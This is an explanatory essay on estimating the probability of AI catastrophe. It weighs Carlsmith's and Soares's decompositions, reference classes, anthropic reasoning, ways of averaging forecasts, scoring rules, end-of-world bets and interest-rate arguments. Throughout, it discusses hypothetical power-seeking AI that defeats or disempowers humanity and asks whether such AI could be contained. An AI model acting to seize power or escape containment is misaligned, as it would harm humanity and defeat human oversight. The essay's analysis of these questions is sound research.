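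Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, made these objections to a philosophy blogger's five-stage estimate of 2.6%. The blogger gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that no near-disaster leads to a shutdown, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. Harms's list of missing routes included AI that gradually outcompetes people and deliberate misuse, though the blogger had estimated misuse separately at 8%. The blogger had already defended himself against the fallacy in his original post, writing that he assumed the earlier failures at each stage and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things an argument needs. Harms thought that stating the assumption was not enough to avoid the error.

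Harms showed that splitting an estimate into steps can exaggerate danger as easily as it can hide it. Assigning a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence to each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of catastrophe, even though 99% sounds generous for any single year.

Comparing the product of people's answers to each step with their direct answer gives some idea of how much the splitting matters. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six premises together. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave 65% overall, while his premises multiply to 44%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average answers to six steps multiply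 to 18.7%, while their direct answers average 23.2%. The product is lower in all three cases, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only the superforecasters' gap is proportionally large. The direct answer is not necessarily better, because people can forget that several separate things have to go wrong.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He called his 5% a lower bound and gave examples of routes to catastrophe that his premises miss, such as someone building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity. He also redid the estimate with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He admitted that this check is weak, because he had adjusted his probabilities to be consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

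### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, reviewed the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He also objected that presenting the argument as a list of things that must all go wrong makes survival look easy, since humanity survives if any one of them doesn't happen. Someone who is unsure and gives each of six premises 50% will conclude that humanity has a 63-in-64 chance of surviving.

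Soares illustrated the reverse, in which survival depends on several conditions all holding. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and competently. If these have moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. His *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) lists many more things that have to go right. For example, a leading developer must have enough time to align its system, researchers must notice every lethal problem in advance, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones. He put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

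The same objections apply to this list. Soares accepted that his items are correlated, because a world able to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the rest. The probability of survival is therefore at least the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A commenter also pointed out that the list assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which many people doubt. Carlsmith replied to the shorter illustration that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve the problem if it is easy.

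In the example with three safeguards, the risk is 36.5% if one working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe. If all three must work, 36.5% is the chance of survival, and the risk is 63.5%. Treating the safeguards as independent would have given risks of 12.5% and 87.5%, so much of the apparent gap between the two framings comes from ignoring the shared cause. The remaining 27 points depend on whether one safeguard can in fact make up for the failure of another.

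Carlsmith argued that some claims require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. When a claim instead depends on a single underlying cause, he concluded, a good decomposition makes that cause a premise of its own. For AI, "the world responds competently" would be an obvious candidate.

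### What "Dissolving AI Risk" does with uncertainty about each step

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each premise, although he was unsure of all of them. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that this uncertainty changes the result. Its method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one of the 42 survey answers at random. It then multiplies the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world, and repeats the process 5,000 times. Each result is the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming someone invents AGI.

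Just over half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Low answers have more influence than high ones because a single step at 1% limits the product to 1%. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, an average that very small values pull down sharply.

A smaller version with the same three safeguards shows how this happens. Each safeguard's probability of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others, so there are eight equally likely combinations.

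| Safeguards with a 90% chance of failing | Number of worlds | Risk of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%. The median, halfway between 0.9% and 8.1%, is 4.5%, and the geometric mean is 2.7%. Seven of the eight worlds have a risk below the mean, because one dangerous world contributes almost three-quarters of the total risk.

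Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely, at 5% of the cost of a catastrophe. Someone who relies on the median of 4.5% will reject it. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the precaution costs 5. Taking it in all eight worlds costs 40 in total, while the expected losses without it add up to 100. The median is misleading because most of the expected loss comes from one untypical world. A person who does not know which world they are in should therefore take the precaution and use the mean of 12.5% as their probability of catastrophe.

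When each step is drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the mean probability across the simulated worlds stays close to the survey's 18.7%. The essay's calculation therefore does not show that a person who believed that figure should lower their estimate to 1.6%. The author seems partly aware of this and accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% is a fair betting price.

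The essay's practical advice is sounder. It recommends finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and preparing a separate strategy for each. In the example, a person who knew which world they were in would take the precaution only in the four riskiest, which would reduce the total cost from 40 to 22.8. According to the essay, the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power.

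The steps may also be correlated, and the author calls the method "incredibly brittle" when they are. If general competence determines the strength of all three safeguards, half of the worlds in the example have a risk of 72.9% and half have a risk of 0.1%, so safe worlds are no longer the majority. Drawing each step separately also combines one respondent's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, even if few people hold both views.

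Another limit is that the author found only Carlsmith's model to build on. It treats the danger as coming from a single AGI, although containing one does not guarantee containing the next. The simulated spread also comes from the opinions of 42 volunteers, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Models of narrower harms

Decomposition has a longer history in engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which split a reactor disaster into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues adapt this approach to harms from AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks.

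One way to estimate risk is to multiply how often someone starts an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage if it does. For cyberattacks, this requires estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the cost of a successful attack. In an invented example, 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, for a total of 200. Each attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. At $2 million each, the ten successful attacks cost $20 million. If AI raises the success rate at the hardest stage from 25% to 50%, the expected cost doubles.

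Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how much each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given score on a relevant test. They give a best guess and a range. A computer draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage. The result might be a 10% chance that yearly losses exceed some amount, which a regulator could compare with a limit set in advance.

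Cyberattacks happen often, so people can check parts of such a model against experience. If it predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly damage does not rise, something in the model is wrong. Nobody can check Carlsmith's disempowerment premise this way.

Even so, Murray and colleagues report that there is too little data on harm clearly caused by AI to validate their models properly. They still rely largely on expert judgement to link test scores to real damage. They hope to extend the method to biological weapons and loss of control, but do not claim that it suits diffuse harms that build up through long chains of effects, such as labour market disruption.

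*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why methods from nuclear power and aerospace fit AI poorly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose AI system, because it operates in open-ended settings and its reasoning is opaque. Any route to catastrophe the modellers fail to imagine is missing from the total, as it is from Carlsmith's estimate.

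Jackson and colleagues compare models built from separate scenarios with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each event changes the probability of others. A network can include a shared cause, such as general competence, which addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about steps that are not truly conditional. People can also update the network as new test results or incidents arrive. But a network needs many more probabilities than a simple chain, and experts find it hard to give reliable ones. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

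## How much weight should past cases and other people's estimates get?

A decomposition reflects one person's view of how events would unfold. That person can check it against similar past cases and other people's estimates. Either comparison can change the result by a factor of several, and both involve choices that a reader can't see from the final number.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class to people of the same age or with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who give this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such class exists for extinction by AI. Other writers have proposed several,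 with very different implications.

One possible reference class is failed predictions of the world's end. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that people expected to destroy civilisation, and puts fear of AI next in the series. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a record with no successes. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If 100 such predictions had all failed, the rule would put the chance of the next one coming true at 1 in 102, or about 1%.

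But a list of predictions chosen because they failed is not a fair sample of warnings, and some of the dangers on it, such as nuclear war, remain. Scott Alexander argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that citing people's mistaken fear of coffee shows only that a warning can be wrong, which nobody doubted. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 forum post, objects to using past prophecies of doom as the reference class, because most of the prophets were cranks or zealots who knew little about the science. It instead compares AI with cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and counts nuclear weapons as the only other such case.

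The reference class also includes other cases. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes physicists on the Manhattan Project who asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and biologists who in 1974 paused some experiments on combining the DNA of different organisms. In 1999 physicists examined whether a new particle collider could destroy the planet. None of these cases ended in catastrophe. Others remain open, such as the dispute over whether sending messages into space could attract hostile aliens. Big Think describes a recent warning about microbes made of mirror-image molecules, which might evade our immune defences.

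Three resolved cases are too few to support a reliable estimate. Laplace's rule would give the next one a 20% chance of catastrophe, but only because the rule adds an imaginary catastrophe to the count. The scientists involved also thought the risks were tiny. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. The collider physicists' most cautious upper limit was 1 in 100,000. Paul Berg, who chaired the biologists' committee, said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, and recalled in 2015 that its members had privately believed there was probably "little or no risk". So experts in these three cases gave no estimate close to the AI researchers' median of 5%. The physicists also had an agreed theory from which to calculate the risk, which AI researchers did not.

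The class of dangerous technologies is more reassuring. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt compiled records of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He estimated that the chance of an event killing at least 10% of humanity within a decade is about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. No new technology has directly caused such an event, or even one that killed 1% of humanity. But most technologies cannot copy themselves, adapt to new conditions or work together in groups, and Steinhardt thinks AI systems can. Historical causes of catastrophe, such as diseases and armies, often have those properties. He therefore expected AI to add ten percentage points to the 5%.

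The most alarming comparison is with a more capable species displacing others. According to Steinhardt, about 34% of mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. Following other research, he attributes the extinctions mainly to humans and partly to climate change. This suggests a risk in the tens of percent for a species that meets a more capable one. But the extinctions took up to 40,000 years and mostly affected large, slow-breeding animals, and most mammals survived. Unlike those animals, people also design the AI systems that might displace them and can test those systems beforehand.

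Someone unsure which reference class fits AI can give each one a weight. Suppose she thinks AI is 80% likely to resemble earlier technologies, with a 0.1% risk, and 20% likely to resemble a more capable species, with a 30% risk. Her estimate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 6.1%, nearly all of it from the species comparison. If she gave that comparison only 5%, her estimate would be about 1.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that history does not supply these weights, but the calculation still shows that her estimate depends mostly on how likely she thinks AI is to act like a competitor rather than a tool.

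### What our survival can tell us

Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low, so the absence of a past human extinction may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers.

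Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all generations, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life. Nearly all worlds with many eruptions are then dead. In the worlds that still have people, survivors typically find evidence of an eruption in only one generation in 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they observe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates. Such a world has a 55% chance of getting through each generation, so its chance of lasting 100 generations is about 1 in 10²⁶. People who have lasted that long have overwhelming evidence that they live somewhere safer. The low number of eruptions in survivors' records and the evidence from survival cancel out, so the observed rate is a good guide. Thomas also imagines a Martian who learns about the Earth's history and whose existence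 never depended on the Earth's survival. She would take the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth have almost the same evidence. He expects some philosophers to disagree about how much a person can infer from their own existence.

For natural risks, any correction seems modest. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They then allowed for the possibility that a species needs a long time to develop science and examine its own past, which changed the limits by less than a factor of two in their simplest model. The lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly have developed science early, so they would see a short history. The record becomes uninformative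 only if early science is nearly impossible, which they found implausible.

Observer selection therefore weakens one argument for safety at most, and gives no positive reason to expect extinction. It does not affect the evidence from smaller disasters, because people would have been around to record a technology that killed a tenth of humanity. Even without observer selection, "we are still here" is a poor reply to a warning about AI because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, a long record of survival offers no guarantee against dangers that our ancestors never faced.

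### Two ways to average

Deferring to other people means moving an estimate towards theirs because they may know or judge better. Suppose a person's inside view is 40%, a group she trusts says 1%, and she gives the group 60% of the weight. The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 1% = 16.6%.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reaches its figure by giving 40% of the weight to its author's inside view of 42.22% and 60% to superforecasters, whose median for a ten-percent catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He calls the 60% "largely arbitrary". He respects superforecasters' record on short-range questions, but they have underestimated AI progress before.

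The main alternative is to average log-odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The log-odds are the base-10 logarithm of the odds, which is the power to which 10 must be raised to give the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −3.00 |
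| 1% | 0.0101 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −0.95 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.18 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.00 |

On this scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is as large as the step from 50% to about 9%. The weighted average in the example is 0.4 × (−0.18) + 0.6 × (−2.00), or about −1.27, which corresponds to odds of 0.054. The probability is therefore about 5%, less than a third of the earlier answer from the same two opinions and weights.

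Averaging log-odds gives very low estimates more weight than averaging probabilities does. If the trusted group said 0.01% instead of 1%, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 16.6% to 16.0%, while the log-odds average would fall from about 5% to 0.3%. This is sensible if the group would only give such an extreme number for a good reason. Random errors also tend to push an average of probabilities towards 50%, because the scale stops at 0% and 100%, as Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Averaging log-odds arguably avoids this.

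Log-odds averages also respond consistently to new evidence. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the combined odds double whether people update before or after they combine their views. With averaged probabilities, the order changes the result. In the example, updating first gives 24% and combining first gives 28%.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log-odds. If one of two sources is roughly right and nobody knows which, the correct answer is the average of their probabilities, weighted by how likely each source is to be right. A person who is 40% confident in her own model and 60% confident in the group's should say 16.6%. Averaging log-odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each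 of the other two. Averaging their log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds both give some people too much influence. If a 40% estimate has 40% of the weight, the average probability is at least 16%, even if everyone else is certain there will be no catastrophe. When log-odds are averaged instead, one person's estimate of exactly 0% makes the result 0%.

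You can't tell from the numbers alone which problem is worse. One commenter on the post imagined nine people who give a lottery ticket a 1-in-100-million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 100, which is far too high. In a reply, the same ten numbers are estimates of the chance that a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, but the tenth is the one to trust, having looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

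*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that averaging probabilities is the most common way to combine forecasts in fields such as meteorology and economics, and that it often beats more sophisticated methods. But commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that averaging log odds or taking the median did better on the forecasting website Metaculus. These comparisons use questions with known answers, where many people make noisy guesses from similar information.

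Disagreement about AI catastrophe looks less like noise. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 people. One group was worried about AI and put the probability of catastrophe at about 25%, while the other was sceptical and put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and, in Karger's view, largely understood each other's arguments, yet they hardly converged. If the two groups have different models of the world and one is roughly right, averaging their probabilities makes more sense than averaging their log-odds. With equal weights, the first method gives 12.6% and the second gives 1.8%. Neither figure is close to what either group believes, so anyone who reports one should also report the two estimates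 behind it.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end at 25%. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds from 1 to 1/3, so together their evidence cuts the odds to 1/9, and someone who trusts them both should say 10%. If they had both read the same study, the answer would be 25%. Most real groups are somewhere in between, and Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model forecasters as having partly overlapping information.

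Deference adds to this overlap. Suppose five researchers form their inside views separately. One thinks 10% and the other four think 40%, so the average is 34%. They publish in turn, starting with the one at 10%. Each of the others reports the midpoint between her own view and the average of the figures already published. The five published figures are 10%, 25%, 28.8%, 30.6% and 31.8%, which average about 25%. The first researcher's view now has 49% of the weight in the average instead of 20%. Readers see four estimates between 25% and 32% and can't tell that all four researchers would say 40% on their own. A reader who then defers to the 25% average counts the first researcher's view again.

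Adjusting towards other people's estimates can also hide disagreement, even when the average doesn't change. If the five had each moved halfway towards the true average at the same time, it would have stayed at 34%, but the gap between the lowest and highest estimates would have halved. They would seem to agree more without having learned anything about AI.

People can avoid much of this by reporting their inside view and their all-things-considered estimate separately. Anyone combining opinions should use the inside views, but someone making a decision should use their own all-things-considered estimate. If a survey in 2024 had recorded only Hinton's adjusted figure, it would have left out his much higher inside view, and the answer listed as his would partly have reflected other people's opinions.

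Giving the inside view and the all-things-considered estimate separately also shows where a change came from. In the year before *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, its author's inside view rose only from about 37.5% to 42.22%, while his all-things-considered estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%. Most of that fivefold increase came from his decision to discount his own view less.

Inside views are not fully independent either. Two researchers who have read the same essays may make the same mistake even if neither defers to anyone. Learning an argument from someone is different from adopting their number, because a person can examine the argument and reject it. But when a hundred people are convinced by the same argument, their agreement counts as fewer than a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

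## Why can the estimate not be scored like an ordinary forecast?

Agreement among forecasters does not show that they are right. People can grade weather and election forecasts once the outcomes are known, but they can do this only partly for forecasts of an AI catastrophe and not at all for forecasts of human extinction.

### How people grade ordinary forecasts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, 60% of the days when she forecasts 60%, and so on. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because one wet day after a forecast of 30% does not show that she made a mistake.

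A forecaster can also be calibrated but unhelpful, for example by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day. Scoring rules therefore grade each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast of rain scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on a wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on a dry one. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.3, or 1.20, on a wet day and −ln 0.7, or 0.36, on a dry one. Lower scores are better under both rules.

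Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Bea can tell unsettled weather from settled weather. She forecasts 60% on the 40 unsettled days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the 60 settled days, six of which are wet. Cal sorts the days as Bea does but forecasts 90% and 1%.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
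| Ann | Yes | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Bea | Yes | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| Cal | No | 0.191 | 0.675 |

Bea scores best under both rules, but Cal beats Ann only under the Brier score. Cal gave rain a 1% chance on six days when it rained, and those days account for about 40% of his total logarithmic penalty. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one forecast to 1, so those days count less against him. The choice of rule therefore matters most when someone gives a tiny probability to something that then happens.

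Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If Ann believes the chance of rain is 30%, she can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 10% or 50%.

### An event that can happen only once

Suppose one forecaster gives an existential catastrophe a 10% chance per decade and another gives it 0.5%. If a decade passes without one, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000025. If the catastrophe happens, the scores are 0.81 and 0.99. Either way, the comparison rests on a single outcome, as it would if two weather forecasters were judged on one day.

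If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be alive to calculate the second pair of scores. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford writes that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction.

This also removes the incentive to forecast honestly. People will read the scores only if the world survives, and in that case the lower forecast always scores better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would therefore get her best published score by reporting 0%.

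A catastrophe that killed ten percent of humanity would leave people to score the forecasts. Human disempowerment might too, but it counts only if it is permanent, and nobody could confirm permanence by a forecast's deadline.

### How much a quiet decade tells us

Survival provides some evidence for the lower forecast. The lower forecaster gave a decade without catastrophe a probability of 0.995 and the higher one gave it 0.90, so the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is on one view than the other) is 0.995/0.90, or about 1.11 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the two forecasters should move to about 52.5% for the lower one and 47.5% for the higher one. Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" will therefore have lost very little credibility if no catastrophe has happened by 2036.

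If the risk stays constant, each further quiet decade multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.5% forecaster by 1.11. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 300 years. If the 10% forecaster were right, humanity would have only about a 4% chance of lasting that long. A single catastrophe with survivors would favour the 10% forecaster by 20 to 1 at once, because 10% is 20 times 0.5%.

Survival is even weaker evidence for one estimate over another when both are small. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If humanity reaches 2100, someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should give the superforecasters' figure a 50.7% chance. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take over 8,700 years.

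Insurers also estimate small probabilities, but they have many trials. With 100,000 houses, a yearly fire risk of 1 in 400 produces about 250 fires and a risk of 1 in 800 produces about 125, so one year is enough to tell the two risks apart. Extinction forecasters get no such feedback. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

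The risk is also unlikely to be constant. Someone who expects nearly all the danger to follow the arrival of superintelligence predicts quiet decades before then, just as a sceptic does, so those decades are no evidence against her. The worried and sceptical groups in Karger's later project disagreed widely about catastrophe by 2100, but for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. A thousand years without any of those outcomes would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.6, about 1.17 to 1.

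### Bets that cannot pay the winner

Betting usually gives people a reason to state probabilities carefully. But nobody could collect on a ticket that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct, so it would sell for almost nothing whether buyers thought the chance of extinction was 0.5% or 50%.

Prediction markets cannot solve this problem by selling tickets on survival. A ticket that pays $100 if people still exist in 2036 is worth about as much as a government bond that pays $100 in 2036, because the bond would also be worthless after extinction. A ticket's price normally serves as the crowd's probability, but this ticket's price would follow the bond's, so traders could not read a separate probability of extinction from it.

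In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet that paid the pessimist first (Caplan 2017). Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control had ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, so the bet does not cover disempowerment.

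The pessimist can expect to gain from such a deal only if he thinks doom is quite likely. At a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2%, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. Yudkowsky would gain on average only if his chance of having to repay was below about 65%. That means a probability of doom above about 35%, so someone who put it at 20% should have refused the deal.

He also has to spend the money before the world ends. If he keeps it so that he can repay, he gains nothing from being right. If he spends it, the optimist has to trust him to have enough money later. One reader of Caplan's post raised this default risk, and another doubted that both parties or their heirs would remember to settle.

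Caplan's willingness to bet doesn't reveal much about his beliefs either. His alternative was to save the $100, and extinction would wipe out his savings as well as his winnings. He called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief of his own. He had lost two large bets in 2016, and joked that he was using Caplan's record of winning bets to help humanity.

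In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Colbourn received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same 2030 deadline. Because he would repay double in under four years, this is like borrowing at more than 19% a year after inflation.

Colbourn also took €10,000 in a similar bet that runs to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he thought AGI was at most five years away and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in 10 million a year. These bets can show whether someone thinks doom is likelier than not, but not how unlikely they think it is, because people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at one in 10 million would both want the optimist's side.

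A loan would need much finer terms to distinguish a 10% forecast from a 0.5% one. If we ignore ordinary interest, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over a decade would accept $100 now and repay up to $111.11 at the end of it. Someone who gives it a 0.5% chance would want at least $100.50 back for lending the $100. The gap is about 1% a year, and a modest doubt about whether the borrower will repay could easily outweigh it.

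This also weakens Caplan's complaint that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years makes a loan at 5% interest feel like one at 4%, which is little reason to borrow that much. His complaint is stronger against someone who expects the world to end within five years.

### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates are the price of trading money now for money later, so perhaps they already reflect lenders' and borrowers' fear of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

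If people expect to die soon, they have little reason to save. If they expect to be far richer soon, they also have little reason to save, because the money is more useful to them now. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate rises. Economists summarise this as

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is the growth rate, and σ is how much people care about keeping their spending even over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A higher risk of extinction raises ρ. In an extreme example from the post, a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and expects the same income if they survive, would gain from borrowing at any real rate below 100%.

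Chow and colleagues then applied a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They gave it a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% by the late 2030s. They assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Their model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without any prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the model's rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or were making an enormous mistake.

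Even if this is right, we can infer very little about p(doom) from it. When the assumed chance that transformative AI kills everyone was raised from 0% to 100%, the model's rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) that "doom" and "bliss" (an end to material scarcity) have the same effect on asset prices in their model, because money is useless after either.

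The signal is also small. An extinction risk of 10% per decade adds about one percentage point to ρ, and a risk of 0.5% adds about 0.05 points. Even without AI, the model overstates the 2022 rate by 1.2 points, which is more than the difference between those two forecasts.

### Objections to reading risk from interest rates

The evidence that mortality risk affects saving comes from individuals. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a finding that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They found essentially no direct evidence on existential risk and interest rates.

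Expecting a disaster that leaves survivors may have the opposite effect. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people who fear hard times save more, which lowers interest rates. Investors who expected a ten-percent catastrophe might therefore accept lower rates than investors who expected none.

Growth may not have a simple effect on real interest rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". For example, in some models where growth brings new kinds of goods, people can expect faster growth without real rates rising.

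It is also unclear who would correct a mistaken price. One reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argued that no financial analyst is paid to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending. Chow and colleagues point out that an investor can bet on rising interest rates by selling borrowed bonds, and they estimated that the American market was mispriced by $1 trillion if short timelines were right. Paul Christiano has written that he made such a bet. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money, which won't happen if catastrophe comes without warning.

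### What interest rates have done since

Andrews and Farboodi's expanded study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), examines how US government bonds responded to major model releases by leading AI companies on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that buyers of the bonds earn, fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen.

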